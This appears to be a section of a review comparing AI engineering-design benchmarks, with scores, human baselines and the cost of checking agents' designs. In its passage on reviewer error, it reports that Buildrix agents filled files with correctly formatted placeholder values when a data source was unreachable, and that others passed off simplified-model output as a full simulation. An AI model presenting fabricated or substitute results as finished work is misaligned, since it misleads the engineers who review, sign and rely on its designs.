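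EngDesign was far from saturated when its results came out. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes its 101 design tasks, which range from computer chips and operating systems to robots and structures. Programs test most designs by simulation, and a design passes only if it meets every requirement. OpenAI's o3 did best, passing 34.4% of its attempts, and all 12 models failed every task on analog circuits. The leaderboard dates from June 2025, so a late-2026 model would probably do much better, but Han and colleagues cite no newer result showing that the benchmark is nearly solved.

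A newer test, *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026), allows a direct comparison because it includes the configuration that leads PLE, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. Agents had to build 100 mechanical parts in FreeCAD, a free design program, and the same configuration came first with 61.0%. It averaged 84.7% on the 40 tasks that start from an engineering drawing, which implies about 45% on the 60 that start from a written description. In EngiWorld, which tests agents on professional engineering software, Gao and colleagues found a best score of 44.7, by Claude Opus 5. Agents may be close to the maximum score on some textbook questions, but they still fall well short of it on tests that require a working design.

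### What the older tests leave out

A PLE task starts with finding the governing document among 61 files, which EngDesign, Frontier-Eng and DrafterBench do not require. EngDesign prompts contain the full specification and average 779 tokens, a little more than a page of text. In Frontier-Eng, the agent gets the specification, a feasible design and a simulator that checks each revision. DrafterBench has 1,920 tasks, all of them revisions to single drawing sheets.

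A short prompt makes failures easier to explain. If a model breaks a limit in EngDesign, an outdated drawing can't be the cause, because there are no other documents. Guo and colleagues labelled the errors of three models by hand. Lack of domain knowledge and violations of stated constraints made up 55–67% of them, and arithmetic mistakes at most 9%. These models are from 2025 and had no project folder to search, but the result suggests that better document search alone would not fix PLE's hard-constraint failures.

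PLE's agents work through office applications and their own code, but engineering offices often require particular design programs. An agent with a good PLE score could still struggle with those programs. In EngiWorld, only 6 of 168 runs succeeded on tasks that required an agent to carry work across several named programs. Gao and colleagues also posed four of those tasks without naming any software, and 13 of 28 runs succeeded, whereas all 28 had failed when the task prescribed the programs.

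### Designs that run but don't meet the requirements

Several of these benchmarks support PLE's most important finding, that agents meet many requirements but seldom all of them. The clearest evidence is from *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026), which asked eight models to write programs that draw 300 mechanical parts. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 ran and produced a valid solid, and 58.1% of those solids broke at least one stated requirement, such as a dimension, the number of holes or a minimum wall thickness of 1 mm.

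An engineer who checks only the original drawing will miss faults that appear when the design changes. In one generated part, the flange radius also controlled the position of the bolts and the base of a cone. The structural simulation ran at every size, but at the smallest radius it gave a stress of 3.43 megapascals, compared with 1.15 in the reference part.

The models were also much better at editing a part than creating one. Among 2,330 cases that the researchers could score both ways, the model passed only the edit in 1,071 and only the creation task in 231. Models made 247 of 248 edits correctly when the new feature stood apart from the rest of the part, but fewer than half when the edit involved shapes joined to or cut from each other. Linked calculations in a PLE design pose a similar problem.

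The table compares a lenient measure with a stricter one in each study. Two of the studies test other kinds of engineering work. *SimuVerity* (2026) had six agent systems build models in Simulink, a program for simulating machines and control systems. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) checked parts with structural analysis.

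| Study and systems | Lenient measure | Stricter measure |
|---|---|---|
| PLE, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 91% of constraints met | 41.3% of items met every hard constraint |
| CADEngBench, eight models | 42.9% of programs made a valid solid | 18.0% also met the engineering requirements |
| SimuVerity, six agent systems | 68.7% of runs produced a model that runs | 47.9% passed the engineering gate |
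| Son and colleagues, GPT-5.5 on single parts | 27.2% of requirements met | 0 of 20 parts met them all |

The percentages are not comparable between rows, because the studies used different tasks and models, but they drop within every row. CADEngBench probably overstates the drop for current agents, because it tested older models and allowed them only one reply per part, with no chance to run the program and fix it. An agent in PLE can check its work for up to six hours, but Opus 5.5 still broke a hard constraint in most of the items it delivered.

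Models trained to write CAD code don't necessarily do better than general-purpose ones. Singh and Dubey's *CADEngBench* describes a smaller version of the benchmark with 40 tasks. CADCoder, a specialist model, produced a valid shape on 39 of them but passed all the checks on only one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model, passed all the checks on 22 tasks.

### Buildrix and its human engineers

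None of these results includes a score for people, but the building-engineering pilot *Buildrix* does. Its AI agents averaged 78 out of 100, and its human engineers averaged 84. An agent took nine minutes and cost $0.58 per run on average, while the engineers reported spending 8 to 160 working hours on each task.

The pilot has eight tasks, all from projects an engineer had already finished. Five involve operating and controlling buildings, such as calibrating a model of how a building gains and loses heat, or shifting its energy use to another time of day. The other three involve modeling a heat pump, predicting how many people will be in a building the next day, and collecting weather data. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted the tasks at three reasoning levels, producing 143 graded runs on clearly written requests.

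The engineers averaged 84 overall, but they scored only 27 and 56 on two of the eight tasks because the passing thresholds were close to their own results. They averaged about 98 on the other six. The agents trailed the engineers by six points overall but at least matched them on the two low-scoring tasks, so they must have trailed by an average of at least about seven points on the other six.

The success rates are less informative. Agents met every passing threshold in 79% of runs, and the engineers succeeded every time. But the Buildrix team accepted a task only if its engineer's work passed, so the engineers' rate had to be 100% and doesn't show how often a second engineer, given the same files, would pass.

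The agents' results also depended heavily on the wording of the request. Each engineer first described the job as they would to a colleague. A language model then asked questions until the objective, files, outputs and scoring rules were clear. On seven tasks with both versions, the average score rose from 27 with the first description to 75 with the clarified one, and the success rate rose from 5% to 76%. Many failures under the first description had little to do with engineering. For example, some agents submitted one combined file when the grader required seven daily ones.

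Clarifying a request took a median of 65 minutes of the engineer's time. At an assumed $100 an hour, that costs about $108, nearly 190 times the $0.58 cost of the agent's run. The total is still small compared with the cost of the 8 to 160 hours the original work took, but $0.58 understates what the job would cost a firm.

With advice from the engineers, the average score fell by three points to 74, and the share of runs that succeeded fell from 79% to 68%. In 15 of 18 runs on the heat-pump task, the AI followed the engineer's method step by step and got the engineer's score of 94.4. In eleven other runs, it examined the errors at each outdoor temperature, found that the pump behaves differently in cold weather, which the engineer's method did not account for, and scored at least 99.5.

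Eight tasks are too few to rank the models. Claude Opus 5.5, which leads PLE, averaged 76, while the smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 84. Some agents also had no internet connection for a task that needed one, and the Buildrix team says those runs have to be repeated.

### How 78 and 50.6% fit together

A Buildrix score of 78 is consistent with a PLE score of 50.6%, because the tests differ in three ways that all make PLE harder.

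- **Tasks.** Most Buildrix tasks require data analysis and programming, which suit a language model with a code tool. The clarified request lists the inputs and explains the scoring, whereas a PLE agent has to find the requirements in the folder and never sees the grader.
- **Scoring.** A Buildrix agent passes by meeting thresholds that the engineer's own result also met. On most co-authored PLE tasks, full marks require matching a lower limit on cost that may be out of reach, and one broken hard constraint removes 60% of the score.
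- **Selection.** Every Buildrix task is one that an engineer had completed successfully. Every co-authored PLE task is one on which Claude Opus 5 had scored below a set threshold.

Buildrix results are mostly evidence about well-specified analysis of building data, while PLE results are better evidence about design work in which the agent has to find the rules itself. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from Buildrix that agents are almost as good as engineers, or from PLE that they are half as good.

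### No human score on PLE

Han and colleagues report no score for human engineers, so a score of 50% on PLE doesn't show that a model is half as capable as an engineer. An engineer probably wouldn't score 100%. Under the usual formula for co-authored tasks, a cable design that meets every constraint and earns half of the credit available for low cost scores 70%. If the engineer breaks one hard constraint by mistake, the score falls below 40%, even if a colleague would have caught the mistake in review.

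The engineers who validated the tasks can't serve as a human baseline, because they could see the reference solutions and their job was to judge and harden the tasks. A fair baseline needs engineers who have never seen the task and get the same folder and instruction as the agent. They should also work alone at first, since an agent has no colleague to check its design.

A baseline from human engineers would be affordable. If each of the 29 public tasks took an engineer 20 hours at $100 an hour, one attempt at all of them would cost $58,000. Google paid almost six times that to have the benchmark written and validated. Testing engineers on even ten tasks would show whether they typically score near 50% or near 90%, which would change how we interpret the agents' results.

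PLE's cost figures don't show whether an agent is cheaper than an engineer. A run of the best configuration costs $17.18, but PLE doesn't report what an engineer would charge for the finished design or how much time it would take to check and repair the agent's work. The average fee of $4,663 for an expert-authored task paid for writing the task, not for solving it.

### Would an engineer sign the design?

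PLE is meant to test whether a licensed reviewer would sign an agent's design, but Han and colleagues don't report showing any of the designs to one. A reviewer might reject a design with a perfect score because nobody could reach the pump for maintenance, or might correct a single cable in a design that failed a check and then accept it.

An engineer who signs a design is also personally responsible for it, whoever or whatever did the calculations. The long-standing code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers bars engineers from signing plans that were not prepared under their direction and control. An engineer who gives an agent a folder and receives a finished package an hour later would have to decide how much checking counts as control.

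Whether the agent saves any work depends on how long its designs take to check. Suppose a design takes an engineer ten hours, 40% of the agent's designs are acceptable, and the engineer has to redo the rest from scratch. The agent then saves an average of four hours per design, so if checking each one also takes four hours, it saves nothing. If the engineer can repair each faulty design in two hours, the average saving before checking rises to almost nine hours. PLE doesn't measure checking or repair time.

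Some errors will also get past the reviewer. If 60 of 100 designs are faulty and the reviewer catches nine in ten of those, the reviewer will sign six faulty designs along with the 40 sound ones, so 13% of the signed designs will be faulty. The real rate would depend on what the errors look like, and agents can produce errors that look like finished work. When the weather service was unreachable in Buildrix, agents in nine runs filled their files with placeholder values in the correct format. In other runs, agents submitted the output of a simplified model when the task required a full simulation. The Buildrix team worries that engineers will check less as they come to trust the agents more.

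A reviewer's comments might also improve the agent's work, but PLE doesn't test this because it allows only one submission. Guo and colleagues tested similar feedback on 71 EngDesign tasks, giving the model its score and the test logs after each attempt. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60% of the tasks. A human reviewer's comments would be less complete than a grader's log, so they could help less in an office.

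### How quickly such scores can change

The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly a low score can become out of date. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, with 240 projects that freelancers had completed for real clients. An agent succeeds on a project if its work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of them. Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026.

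PLE scores may not rise at the same rate, partly because PLE already gives credit for incomplete work. But the share of designs that pass every hard constraint could rise quickly, because a small improvement on each check greatly raises the chance of passing them all. The leading model may also change. Claude Opus 5.5 scored well above the older Fable 5 on PLE, but Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index.
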